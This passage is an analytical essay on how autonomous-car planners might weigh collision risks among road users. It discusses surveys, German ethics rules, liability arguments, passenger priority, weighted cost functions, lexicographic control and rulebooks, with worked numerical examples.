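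Geisslinger's survey is a first attempt to involve the public. Each of its nine questions described two people, each with a probability of a collision and a harm score, and asked participants to choose between two ways of distributing the risk. After he excluded people who had answered a question in less than two seconds, 247 participants remained. About 80 percent were men, and most were German. Their individual weights varied widely around the averages, and those for maximin spread over about 85 percentage points.

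The weights also do not transfer directly from the survey to the planner. One survey question compared a worst harm of 0.6 with a worst harm of 1, a maximin difference of 0.4 when no exponent is applied. In the planner, with γ = 26, the same difference would be almost 1. A weight of 0.35 from the survey therefore does not represent the participants' views in a planner with a different γ. Asking people to choose between complete trajectories and then fitting the weights and γ together would avoid this problem.

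The risk limit leads Geisslinger and colleagues to ask how much risk a society will accept in exchange for mobility. Governments already answer this implicitly when they set speed limits. The researchers suggest the safety of human drivers as a starting point, but expect people to demand much greater safety from automated cars. A public authority seems the right body to set the limit, because the limit applies to people who never chose to use such a car. The same seems true of the weights and γ, which also affect who faces the danger.

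### Training a driver with the same principles

Li and Okhrin use the total-risk, equality and maximin terms, without responsibility, in their driving program, called EthicAR. Its trial-and-error training, known as reinforcement learning, rewards progress, speed and smooth driving, while the three terms make up a separate cost. Training looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of [J(π) − λ · (D(π) − η)]

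Here π is the way the program drives, J is its expected reward, D is its expected cost over time and η is a limit on that cost. The factor λ rises while D exceeds η and falls while D is below it. The developers therefore do not have to set a fixed weight for safety against speed, but they still have to choose η and the weights of the three terms. The limit is also weaker than a maximum acceptable risk, because it applies to the expected cost over time, and safe driving at other times can offset a dangerous moment for one person.

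Li and Okhrin trained the program for 1.5 million time steps on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, and tested it on 75 others. High-risk moments were rare, so the training replayed them more often. For comparison, they trained a selfish version whose cost included only the car's own risk. The table shows average risks in the test.

| Cost limit η | Own risk, ethical | Own risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish |
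|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.099 |
| 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.157 |
| 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.119 |

A standard version with no risk cost had an average risk of 0.082 for itself and 0.398 for others, so both versions of EthicAR were much safer. The ethical version was safer for other road users than the selfish version at every limit. It was also safer for itself at the two stricter limits, but not at a limit of 1.0, so Li and Okhrin's conclusion that considering others also makes the automated car safer holds only for the stricter limits. The results varied a lot. At a limit of 0.6, for example, the ethical version's average risk to others was 0.071 with a standard deviation of 0.074, and 75 scenarios are few for distinguishing such similar averages.

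In one test scenario, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The ethical version of EthicAR stays behind and keeps the risk to others at or below 0.1, while the standard version tries to overtake with very little space. The program has no rule about cyclists. To calculate the cost, Li and Okhrin used the recorded movements of cyclists and pedestrians, with random noise added. A car on the road would have to predict those movements, so its risk estimates would be less accurate.

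The same cost terms worked much less well in a simpler version of the program that had no memory of earlier moments. At all three limits, this version put others at greater risk when it counted everyone's risk than when it counted only the car's own. At a limit of 0.6, the average risk to others was 0.213 with the ethical cost and 0.158 with the selfish one. Li and Okhrin attribute such results to ineffective training. The Munich planner compares the costs of its sampled trajectories directly, so a change in the weights takes effect immediately. In a trained program, the weights influence only the learning, so developers have to test whether the car drives as they intended when they set the weights.

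## Whether some people's risk may count for more or less

The total-risk, equality and maximin rules apply the same formula to everyone. A designer could instead give each person a moral weight k and minimise

J = k₁R₁ + k₂R₂ + … + kₙRₙ

If every k is 1, this is the total-risk rule. If a pedestrian's k is 2, the planner will accept up to twice as much added risk to someone else as it removes from the pedestrian. Different proposals for unequal weights base them on a person's age or health, whether the person caused the danger, is riding in the automated car, or takes part in motor traffic at all, and how easily a collision would injure them.

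### Age, sex and other personal features

Germany has the most detailed official rules on how an autonomous car may weigh risks to different people. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, industry representatives and a Catholic bishop to write ethical guidelines. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules, three of which deal with unavoidable harm.

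Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. Rule 8 concerns choices between one life and another. These choices depend on the situation, so the Commission thinks nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It is unlawful in Germany for a human driver to kill one person to save several others, but a court may later find the driver not culpable. The Commission doubts that anyone can turn such a judgment into a general instruction in advance.

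Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

The German parliament put some of this into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The wording comes from the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021).

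| Question | Ethics Commission, rules 7 and 9 | Road Traffic Act, section 1e |
|---|---|---|
| Life against property | Injury to people outweighs damage to property and animals | Human life has the highest priority |
| Personal features | No distinction in unavoidable accidents | No weighting when every option endangers someone's life |
| Number of victims | No offsetting, but programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | A general duty to avoid and reduce harm |
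| Uninvolved people | Others must not sacrifice them | No specific rule |

Neither text fully defines "personal feature". The Commission's examples all describe what a person is like, so crossing against a red light or riding in the automated car probably falls outside the ban.

Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist and member of the Commission, bases the ban on human dignity. In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, he rejects programming a car to hit the person with the walking frame if in doubt, even if most drivers would do so. Respondents to the Moral Machine survey, however, tended to spare the young. But the Bavarian digital research institute bidt points out that software repeats a choice wherever it runs. Giving less weight to old people's risk would therefore lower their protection near every car running that software, not just near one prejudiced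 driver.

Rules elsewhere are less specific. The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by an independent expert group, recommends reducing the inequality between vulnerable road users and others, and handling dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one, but does not specify what the car should do when it cannot. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, but it does not set weights for different victims.

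### Reducing injuries without offsetting victims

Rule 9 seems to contradict itself, because a car that hits one person instead of three reduces the number of injuries by offsetting one victim against three.

The ban on offsetting reflects a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 2006. The Aviation Security Act had allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The court struck this provision down because the state would be using the innocent people on board as mere objects in an operation to save others, which would violate their dignity and right to life. The court held that this was so even though the people on board probably had little time left to live.

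Lütge sees an important difference between the two cases. The aircraft carries real people whom the authorities can identify, while a programmer reduces casualties in general without knowing who the victims will be.

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, ten accidents occur in which a car must hit either one person or three. If the cars always hit the three, each resident has a 30 in 100,000 chance of being a victim. If they always hit the one, the chance falls to 10 in 100,000. Before the accidents happen, everyone has a reason to prefer cars that hit the one, provided that everyone is equally likely to be in either group.

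But suppose the groups of three are always in cars and the single victims always come from the town's 10,000 cyclists. The second program then raises each cyclist's risk from zero to 1 in 1,000, so the cyclists have no such reason to accept it. Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that minimising total harm usually spreads risk evenly, because nobody can predict who will be where in an accident, but he allows for exceptions such as people who always travel a road in the same direction.

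Lütge's distinction is also less sharp than it looks. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act as a general rule, without knowing who would be on any aircraft. The clearer difference is that under the Act a minister would have decided about particular people, while no official makes a decision during a car crash. It is debatable whether this difference is enough to support the distinction, because by the time of the crash the car's sensors have detected particular people and its program selects among them.

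A planner cannot easily follow both halves of Rule 9 either. If its cost function adds up everyone's risk, the same sum makes it slow down near a school and hit one person rather than three. Designers who want only the first effect would need a separate rule for emergencies. Lütge suggests such a rule for a car on a narrow road between a cliff face and a drop, when a child appears too close for the car to stop. He says programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as hard as it can. This fits the ban on offsetting, but it fits the protection of uninvolved people less well if the child counts as uninvolved.

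### People who caused the danger

Kauppinen argues that fault should count, and that it should usually count before the amount of harm does. His argument has five steps:

1. People have a right not to be harmed, and reducing the total harm is usually not a good enough reason to violate it.
2. People can lose their right against a particular harm through something they do. They are then "liable" to that harm, which does not mean that they deserve it or are to blame.
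3. Someone is at least minimally responsible for a dangerous situation if they could have known that their action created a real risk of it, could have acted differently without unreasonable cost, and acted voluntarily.
4. If an accident is inevitable and the risk can be moved to such a person, that person is liable to it.
5. Anyone able to do so should therefore move the risk from people who are not liable to people who are, unless something more important speaks against it.

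In Kauppinen's main example, three students race each other home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath and hit a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not steer towards the man, even though doing so would endanger one person instead of three. The students took a risk that turned out badly, while the man did nothing that anyone would call risky.

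In a second version, the three are marathon runners, and misleading signs have sent them onto an open road. They had every reason to believe the route was closed to traffic, so they are no more liable than the man on the footpath. In this case, Kauppinen thinks the driver should minimise the harm by steering towards him.

Kauppinen's fourth step goes beyond ordinary self-defence, because the truck, not the students, threatens the man on the footpath. He replies that fairness requires whoever took a gamble to bear the resulting harm, whether or not they are the direct threat. He adds that the students have a weaker complaint than the man because they could have avoided the danger by acting differently.

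A weight in a cost function reproduces only part of this view. Suppose the planner multiplies a responsible person's risk by 1 − r, and every possible collision would be fatal. The truck spares the man on the footpath only if 3(1 − r) is less than 1, which requires r to be above two thirds. With ten students instead of three, r must be above 0.9. If fault takes precedence over numbers, no fixed discount is large enough for every case.

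Strict precedence has the opposite problem. It would let a pedestrian who carelessly glanced at a phone while stepping off the kerb die to spare someone else a broken wrist, which is surely wrong. Kauppinen can avoid this result because he treats liability as a matter of degree, which limits how much harm a person is liable to. A discount also avoids it. With r = 0.5, the planner compares 0.5 for the pedestrian's death with a harm score of 0.05 for the wrist and protects the pedestrian. A workable rule would have to limit both the number of people and the severity of the harm for which fault can be decisive.

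### The careless, the young and people in flight

Three people might run into the road in the same way. The first is an adult who did not bother to look. This person acted voluntarily, could have known of the danger and could easily have waited, so all three of Kauppinen's conditions hold and the adult is liable to some degree.

The second is a four-year-old following a ball. A child of that age can hardly know what running into the road may cause, so the first condition fails and the child's risk should count in full. A twelve-year-old is harder to judge, because the child knows the danger but controls impulses less well than an adult.

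The third person knows that the road is dangerous and runs into it on purpose, but is fleeing an attacker and could be killed by staying on the pavement. The second condition is not met because the alternative was unreasonably dangerous. Kauppinen says the same would be true of the students in his example if they had been fleeing a terrorist attack.

A car that records only positions and speeds cannot tell careless people from children or people who are fleeing. Suppose ten people run out, of whom eight are careless and two are children or fleeing. If the planner halves the weight of all ten, it also halves the weight of the two who are not liable. It could try to recognise children and exempt them, but then it would be using age to decide whose life counts for less. That may violate section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, even though the purpose is to judge fault fairly. Exempting everyone who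 might be a child would be legally safer, but would also cover many careless adults.

Kauppinen doubts that near-future cars can judge recklessness and considers requiring human drivers to take over where collisions with people are likely. He accepts that this would probably cause more accidents in total. His evidence that people are good at judging fault comes from situations such as being pushed in a subway car, where there is time to look at the other person. A driver with one second left has much less information. Lütge also reports that engineers told the German Ethics Commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. Kauppinen's argument therefore supports leaving fault out of the software more strongly than it supports returning control to a human driver.

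### Fault from lawful movements

The Munich planner's responsibility term discounts a person's risk whenever the possible collision lies outside the area that the person could lawfully reach, so the planner does not need to infer the person's intentions. Suppose a pedestrian waiting at a red light could run at 4 metres per second. In two seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 8 metres, including most of the crossing, but the lawful area is only the pavement. If the car predicts a possible collision 2 metres into the road, it assigns responsibility to the pedestrian and discounts their risk. Once the light turns green, the lawful area includes the crossing, and the same collision carries no discount.

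This is much easier to compute than Kauppinen's three conditions, but it measures something else. The planner would discount the risk to the lost marathon runners because they are outside their lawful area, although Kauppinen does not hold them responsible. A lawful driver would avoid this discount, although Kauppinen thinks drivers accept some liability simply by using a dangerous machine. The planner's small standing discount for all drivers partly accounts for this. If the sensors misread the light, the car will also assign fault to the wrong person.

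Applying the discount to predictions also causes a problem. If a car keeps to its own lane while passing a cyclist who is riding correctly in a cycle lane, the two can collide only if the cyclist leaves that lane. Every possible collision therefore lies outside the cyclist's lawful area. With r = 0.5, the planner counts the cyclist's whole risk at half and may let the car pass closer, even though the cyclist has broken no rule and probably never will. The discount would make more sense if the planner applied it only after the sensors had detected someone breaking a rule. It would then affect emergencies but not ordinary passing distances.

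### Passengers

Kauppinen extends his argument to the people who use automated cars. In his example, Jerry keeps his car in good condition, but a freak event sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or drive into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is slightly liable because he chose to use a machine he knew might endanger others. Janey is not liable, because the risk she created by lying in a park was negligible. The programmer has no special duty to either and should therefore direct the risk towards Jerry.

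The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin think that such a user is merely unlucky, because the user has done nothing that other users don't do. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not liability. His reply is fair, but it holds only if the user had a reasonable alternative. A blind person with no bus service may not have had one. A child in the back seat did not choose the car and is no more liable than Janey, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the ravine when the car carries a child.

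Since Jerry's liability is small, Kauppinen suggests a lottery in which the car risks Jerry's life with a probability of perhaps 4/5 and Janey's with 1/5. In a hundred such accidents, the cars would endanger about 80 users and 20 outsiders. An ordinary cost function cannot produce this result, because if the harms are equal and Jerry's weight is even slightly below Janey's, the car would go into the ravine every time.

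Others think a car should favour its passengers, at least a little, because they expect it to act on their behalf. Berkey rejects systematic priority for them. In one of his cases, a human-driven bus is in an automated car's lane on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10 percent chance of dying. The expected deaths are about 27.9 in the bus and 0.1 in the car, so the occupant's life would have to count about 279 times as much as each life on the bus to justify staying in the lane.

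Berkey also worries that if the first automated cars are expensive and put their occupants' safety ahead of other people's, wealthier people will shift risk onto poorer ones. He accepts that occupants could claim some priority if everyone had equal access to the safer technology, because people who kept driving themselves would then be choosing to impose more risk.

### A personal setting or one for everyone

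*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of about 1,900 US residents. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. They also disliked the government enforcing such sacrifices. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without this regulation and 21 with it.

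The surveys covered imaginary purchases and accidents in which someone was certain to die, so they probably exaggerate how much sales would suffer without passenger priority. A real buyer faces only a tiny chance of such an accident. Berkey thinks people would buy a car without passenger priority if they understood how much safer it made them overall.

One response is to let each user choose. In *The ethical knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose a control that runs from altruistic, through impartial, to egoistic, and sets how much the passengers' lives count against other people's. This moves the choice from the manufacturer to the user and makes the user easier to hold responsible. Kauppinen would allow a user to choose self-sacrifice, but not to guarantee their own survival by endangering someone who is not liable. He doesn't think it is too demanding to ask users to accept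 a tiny risk of dying instead.

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that letting people choose their own car's setting would leave everyone worse off, so the state should require the same setting in every car. Their reasoning follows the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Suppose the risk in each of two cars starts at 10 units, and an egoistic setting lowers the risk in your own car by 1 unit and raises it in the other car by 3. Each owner is safer choosing the egoistic setting, whatever the other does, but if both choose it, the risk in each car rises to 12 units.

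| Your setting | Your risk if the other car is impartial | Your risk if the other car is egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 | 13 |
| Egoistic | 9 | 12 |

The egoistic setting is better for you whatever the other person chooses. But if you both choose it, you each have a risk of 12 instead of 10. A mandatory impartial setting prevents this, so even selfish drivers should want it.

The reasoning depends on people endangering one another. A pedestrian has no knob to set, and someone who travels everywhere by car could gain from an egoistic setting that puts pedestrians at risk without ever facing that risk. The case for protecting pedestrians must therefore rest on fairness, since car users' self-interest may not be enough.

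Governments have restricted this kind of self-protection before. Bull bars, rigid metal bars fitted to the front of some cars, protect the car but make collisions more dangerous for pedestrians. A 2005 EU directive required such equipment to pass pedestrian safety tests, which in effect kept rigid bars off new cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compare automated driving with this case in their 2019 paper, since software can also shift risk between people. The precedent supports regulating how cars distribute risk, but restricting bull bars was an easier decision because owners lose little by giving them up, while a passenger-first setting might save the owner's life.

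In *Etične in politične dileme programiranja samovoznih avtomobilov za odločanje o neizogibni škodi*, Klampfer (2022) also thinks society can solve the problem if it is willing to limit consumer choice. He is wary of both compulsion and complete freedom, and suggests that governments nudge buyers towards cars that minimise harm. A nudge may increase sales of these cars, but it doesn't change the incentive shown in the table.

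### Uninvolved and vulnerable people

The last part of Rule 9 protects people who take no part in creating traffic risks. Someone sitting in a roadside café clearly qualifies, but a pedestrian crossing the road is a less clear case. Berkey would include the pedestrian, because walking exposes others to practically no risk. He puts cyclists close to pedestrians because cycling imposes relatively small risks on others.

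If designers gave infinite weight to protecting uninvolved people, no car could drive past a café, because every passing car puts the customers at a tiny risk. The rule is easier to apply as a ban on steering towards uninvolved people to save someone else. That ban would forbid a bus carrying 30 passengers from swerving onto a pavement and killing one person, even if all 30 would otherwise die. Kauppinen's version is more flexible, since he allows the rights of someone who is not liable to be overridden to prevent a catastrophe.

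Vulnerability is a different reason for giving someone extra weight. A cyclist with a harm score of 0.5 already counts five times as much as a car occupant with a score of 0.1 at the same probability of a collision. If the designers double the cyclist's weight because cyclists are easily hurt, they count the same fact twice, and the ratio becomes ten to one. They may have good reasons to double it, but these have to be about something other than injury.

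Berkey argues that people who choose to travel by car should bear more of the risk because they enjoy the benefits and create most of the danger. On this view, it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several of its occupants. Because the argument is about who creates risk, it supports giving extra weight to a pedestrian's risk however robust that person is. It gives no reason to give more weight to a cyclist without a helmet than to one wearing a helmet.

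The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving asks for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable people. Much of this protection does not need a special weight. A planner with equal weights and accurate harm scores will already slow down more for a cyclist than for a van.

### Ranking claims with Ethical Valence Theory

Some designers may want to combine several of these grounds. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose a method for this called Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger when the injury would be worse. Each also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers against people outside. Evans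 and colleagues present the method as a "what if" study and do not recommend any particular profile.

Their example ranks people by age and by how they travel. Children on foot come first, followed by old people on foot, children in vehicles, old people in vehicles, adults on foot and adults in vehicles. A group with more highly ranked members outranks a group with fewer, so a car with one child in it would rank above a minibus full of adults. They discuss two profiles:

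- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the highest-ranked road user, as long as the risk to the car's own passengers is not severe.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the car's own passengers, as long as the risk to anyone ranked above them is not severe.

In the worked case, an automated car carrying a child and two adults must hit a young pedestrian, a wall, or another car carrying a child and an old person. The pedestrian ranks first, the other car second and the automated car third. A risk counts as severe when the speed difference exceeds 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian, or 7.78 for people in a head-on crash. The case allows for imperfect control by giving each manoeuvre a 10 percent chance of ending in a neighbouring outcome.

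| Speed of the automated car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, every collision exceeds its limit. The altruistic car cannot spare the pedestrian without severe risk to its passengers, so it switches to protecting them. The passengers' expected harm, based on the change in speed, is 2.46 if the car aims at the pedestrian, 7.02 for the other car and 12.64 for the wall. The egoistic car switches to protecting the pedestrian, because its preferred choice would put the pedestrian at severe risk. At 27 km/h, hitting the pedestrian or the wall stays below the limits, so the altruistic car protects the pedestrian and the egoistic car protects its passengers.

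The altruistic car therefore hits the pedestrian at exactly the speed at which the pedestrian would suffer most. Each profile checks whether one side's risk is above a limit and then ignores how much worse the other side's risk might be, whereas a weighted sum would compare the two risks.

The people in the other car are also poorly protected. Evans and colleagues judge severity by the speed difference between the two cars. At 27 km/h this is 14.87 metres per second, which is over the limit, so the altruistic car may not choose to hit the other car. If the limit applied instead to the change in the automated car's own speed, as in the Munich harm model, that collision would be permissible, because the change would be at most 5.1 metres per second. The pedestrian's expected harm would be 0.56 whether the automated car hit the other car or the wall, so the tie-break would favour the automated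 car's passengers. Their expected harm is 4.08 if it hits the other car and 4.86 if it hits the wall, so it would hit the other car. This would cause the other car's occupants a harm of 10.85, which the altruistic profile does not count.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that using age conflicts with Rule 9, and suggest ranking people by vulnerability instead. Suppose pedestrians rank above people in vehicles, so people in the two cars rank equally. The egoistic car at 54 km/h then has to spare only the pedestrian. It steers into the other car because that harms its own passengers less than hitting the wall. Removing age makes the ranking lawful, but a designer would still need a rule for people of equal rank.

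## Strict rules and priorities in place of weights

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one term makes up for a loss on any other. Many people think some aims should be exempt from such trades, so that a smoother ride, for example, never makes up for a pedestrian's injury. Engineers can enforce this with constraints, which remove every trajectory that breaks a rule before the planner compares costs. They can also use a strict priority, under which a lower aim counts only when trajectories tie on all higher ones. If every trajectory breaks a rule, constraints leave the planner with none to choose from, but a strict priority always leaves at least one.

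Some of the systems already described use strict priorities in part. The German Ethics Commission gives people's safety strict priority over property, and the Munich planner ranks its validity levels strictly but uses weights within each level.

### Collisions as constraints, traffic law as a cost

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match the cost functions used in control engineering to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and the constraints to deontology, which judges actions by rules.

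They argue against a single cost function partly because a car would need to know far more about the people and objects around it than its sensors can detect in order to minimise total damage. The results could also be unacceptable. A car that minimised damage to everyone might sacrifice its owner. A car that mainly protected its occupants would give pedestrians little weight, because hitting a pedestrian usually injures the occupants less than hitting another car. A designer could weight hitting a pedestrian a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, but such large differences can make the calculation unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands.

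Gerdes and Thornton therefore turn collision avoidance into constraints, which they rank in the style of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding that would break rule 1.
3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding that would break rule 1 or 2.

The rules refer to collisions instead of injuries because a car can classify objects without predicting how badly a crash would injure anyone. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this will sometimes give a worse result, for instance when a minor injury to a pedestrian would prevent much greater property damage. They think society might tolerate this in return for cars that clearly put human life first. But the ranking can also lead to deaths. If a car can either brush a pedestrian at 5 km/h or swerve into an oncoming car at 80 km/h,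 rule 1 requires the swerve. The ranking ignores speed, even though the car's sensors measure it well enough to show that swerving is the wrong choice.

When every trajectory hits something, the constraints have no solution. Gerdes and Thornton deal with this through slack variables, a standard technique that lets the software break a constraint at a high price:

J = J₀ + W₁ · s₁ + W₂ · s₂ + W₃ · s₃

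Here J₀ is the ordinary driving cost, s₁ to s₃ measure how far the trajectory breaks each rule, and W₁ is the largest weight. The planner therefore relies on weights again exactly when harm is unavoidable, and a larger weight does not guarantee priority. Suppose s is the overlap in metres between the car's path and whatever it hits, with W₁ = 100 and W₂ = 10. Hitting a pedestrian with an overlap of 0.1 metres has a cost of 10, and hitting another car with an overlap of 1.5 metres has a cost of 15, so the planner hits the pedestrian. W₁ would have to exceed 150 to enforce the ranking here. A smaller overlap with the pedestrian would require a still larger W₁, which could bring back the numerical problem.

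Gerdes and Thornton considered adding obedience to traffic law as a fourth rule, but decided it works better as a cost. Human drivers cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked van, and Google programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer. In a simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road, and a constraint against collisions applies throughout. If the lane boundaries are also hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and adds to the blockage. If they are costs, the car can pass on the left where overtaking is legal and nothing is coming, or use the shoulder where the other lane is too dangerous.

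### One aim at a time

Lexicographic predictive control avoids weights even in an emergency. In predictive control, software repeatedly uses a model of the car to predict the results of possible steering and braking commands over the next few seconds. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Wang and colleagues published a controller of this kind for automated vehicles in 2020. According to Li and Okhrin, it ranks road users and reduces their collision risk in order, starting with the highest-ranked.

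For three people, the general method has three steps:

1. Find the lowest possible risk R₁ to the highest-ranked person, and keep only the trajectories that achieve it.
2. Among these, find the lowest risk R₂ to the next person, and again keep only the trajectories that achieve it.
3. Among the remaining trajectories, choose the one with the lowest R₃.

In this invented case, a pedestrian steps out from the right while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The pedestrian ranks first, the oncoming driver second and the passenger third.

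| Trajectory | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to oncoming driver | Risk to passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.050 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Slightly left | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Far left, light braking | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| Far left, hard braking | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.120 |

Step 1 keeps the two far-left trajectories. Step 2 selects the one with hard braking because it is safer for the oncoming driver, so step 3 is not needed. Compared with moving slightly left, this choice lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.001 and raises the combined risk of the other two people by 0.3. Minimizing a weighted sum would lead to the same choice only if the pedestrian's risk counted more than 300 times as much as anyone else's.

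### Rulebooks

A complete ranking requires designers to order every pair of aims, including pairs on which nobody has a firm view. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that can leave some pairs unranked. They developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company.

In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds the car spends above 45 km/h, and a rule against harm might measure the energy a collision transfers to human bodies. When the car cannot avoid violating a rule, a smaller violation still scores better than a larger one. No outcome is ruled out in advance, so the planner can always choose one.

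The designers then rank some of the rules above others. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching an obstacle. Trajectory a stops behind it, b squeezes past within the lane, and c and d cross the lane boundary, with d taking the longer way round. Avoiding a blockage ranks highest and a short path lowest. Lane keeping and clearance (the distance from the obstacle) are in between and are not ranked against each other.

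| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Trajectory a is worse than all the others because it alone breaks the top rule. Trajectory c is better than d because it does better on length and they are otherwise equal. But b does better than c on lane keeping and worse on clearance, and no higher rule separates them, so the rulebook does not rank b against c. A developer can settle this by giving one of those two rules priority over the other. The car then takes b if lane keeping ranks higher and c if clearance does.

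Censi and colleagues want national or global regulation, based on public debate, to set the rules and priorities for safety and liability, with manufacturers filling in the rest. They prove that a developer can add a priority, add a new rule at the bottom, or merge rules of equal rank without reversing any strict preference established by the original rulebook. Rules can be merged as a weighted sum, so a rulebook can still contain weights, but only among rules of equal rank.

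nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules when its researchers described them. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups, down to a rule against scaring farm animals.

Another test involved an unavoidable collision. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and cannot stop in time. With a single rule that scores any collision by impact speed, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path leaves more room to brake. If collisions that are the car's fault rank above collisions that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Strict priority for fault has the weakness already described for people who cause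 danger, since it would make the car accept a severe crash that someone else caused to avoid a slight scrape of its own making.

Later work has extended rulebooks in two ways. The original version compares complete outcomes, including everyone else's movements, which a planner cannot know in advance. In 2026, Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original, adapted rulebooks to compare trajectories when outcomes are uncertain. The second extension concerns fast optimisation methods, which improve a trajectory in small steps by following the slope of a single function. A ranked list of rules has no single slope, so *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) combines a fully ranked rulebook into one function with an adjustable parameter. Such a function can reproduce the ranking for a finite list of trajectories if the top weights are large enough. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function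 can reproduce a strict ranking of two quantities that both vary continuously.

### Exact ties almost never occur

Step 2 mattered in the pedestrian example only because two trajectories posed exactly the same risk to the pedestrian. Real risk estimates are calculated from continuous positions and speeds, so two of them will almost always differ at least slightly unless both are zero. Suppose the pedestrian's risk under hard braking were 0.01001 instead of 0.010. The planner would then choose light braking, which lowers the pedestrian's risk by 1 in 100,000 but raises the oncoming driver's by 5 in 100.

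When risks are continuous, the risk to the top-ranked person decides nearly every choice, and the lower-ranked aims have almost no effect. In ordinary traffic, the car would therefore stop whenever a pedestrian came near, which is the freezing robot problem again.

The usual fix is to add a tolerance ε, so that step 1 keeps every trajectory whose R₁ is within ε of the lowest value. With ε = 0.002, step 1 keeps the option of moving slightly left, and step 2 selects it because it is much safer for the oncoming driver. But the tolerance brings back a trade-off between the two people's risks, and unlike a weight, it doesn't compare the size of the loss with the size of the gain. The planner accepts up to 0.002 of extra risk to the pedestrian even if this lowers the driver's risk by only 0.000001, and it rejects any larger extra risk no matter how much safer the driver would be.

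As with limited aggregation, the choice can also depend on a trajectory that the planner rejects. Suppose the planner finds two trajectories with pedestrian risks of 0.0115 and 0.013, and the riskier one is better for the driver. The gap is within the tolerance, so the planner takes the riskier one. If it also finds a trajectory with a pedestrian risk of 0.010 that is the worst of the three for the driver, the limit on pedestrian risk becomes 0.012. The trajectory at 0.013 now exceeds the limit, so the planner takes the one at 0.0115.

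Censi and colleagues create ties through the rules themselves. In one experiment, their clearance rule has the score

κ = max(0, C₀ − l)

where l is the gap between the car and the obstacle and C₀ is the gap that counts as enough. With C₀ = 1.5 metres, gaps of 1.5 and 2 metres both score 0, so lower-ranked aims can decide between them. The score does not depend on which other trajectories the planner finds. Someone still has to decide that 1.5 metres is enough, and this decision sets how much of other people's safety the car gives up for a shorter or smoother path.

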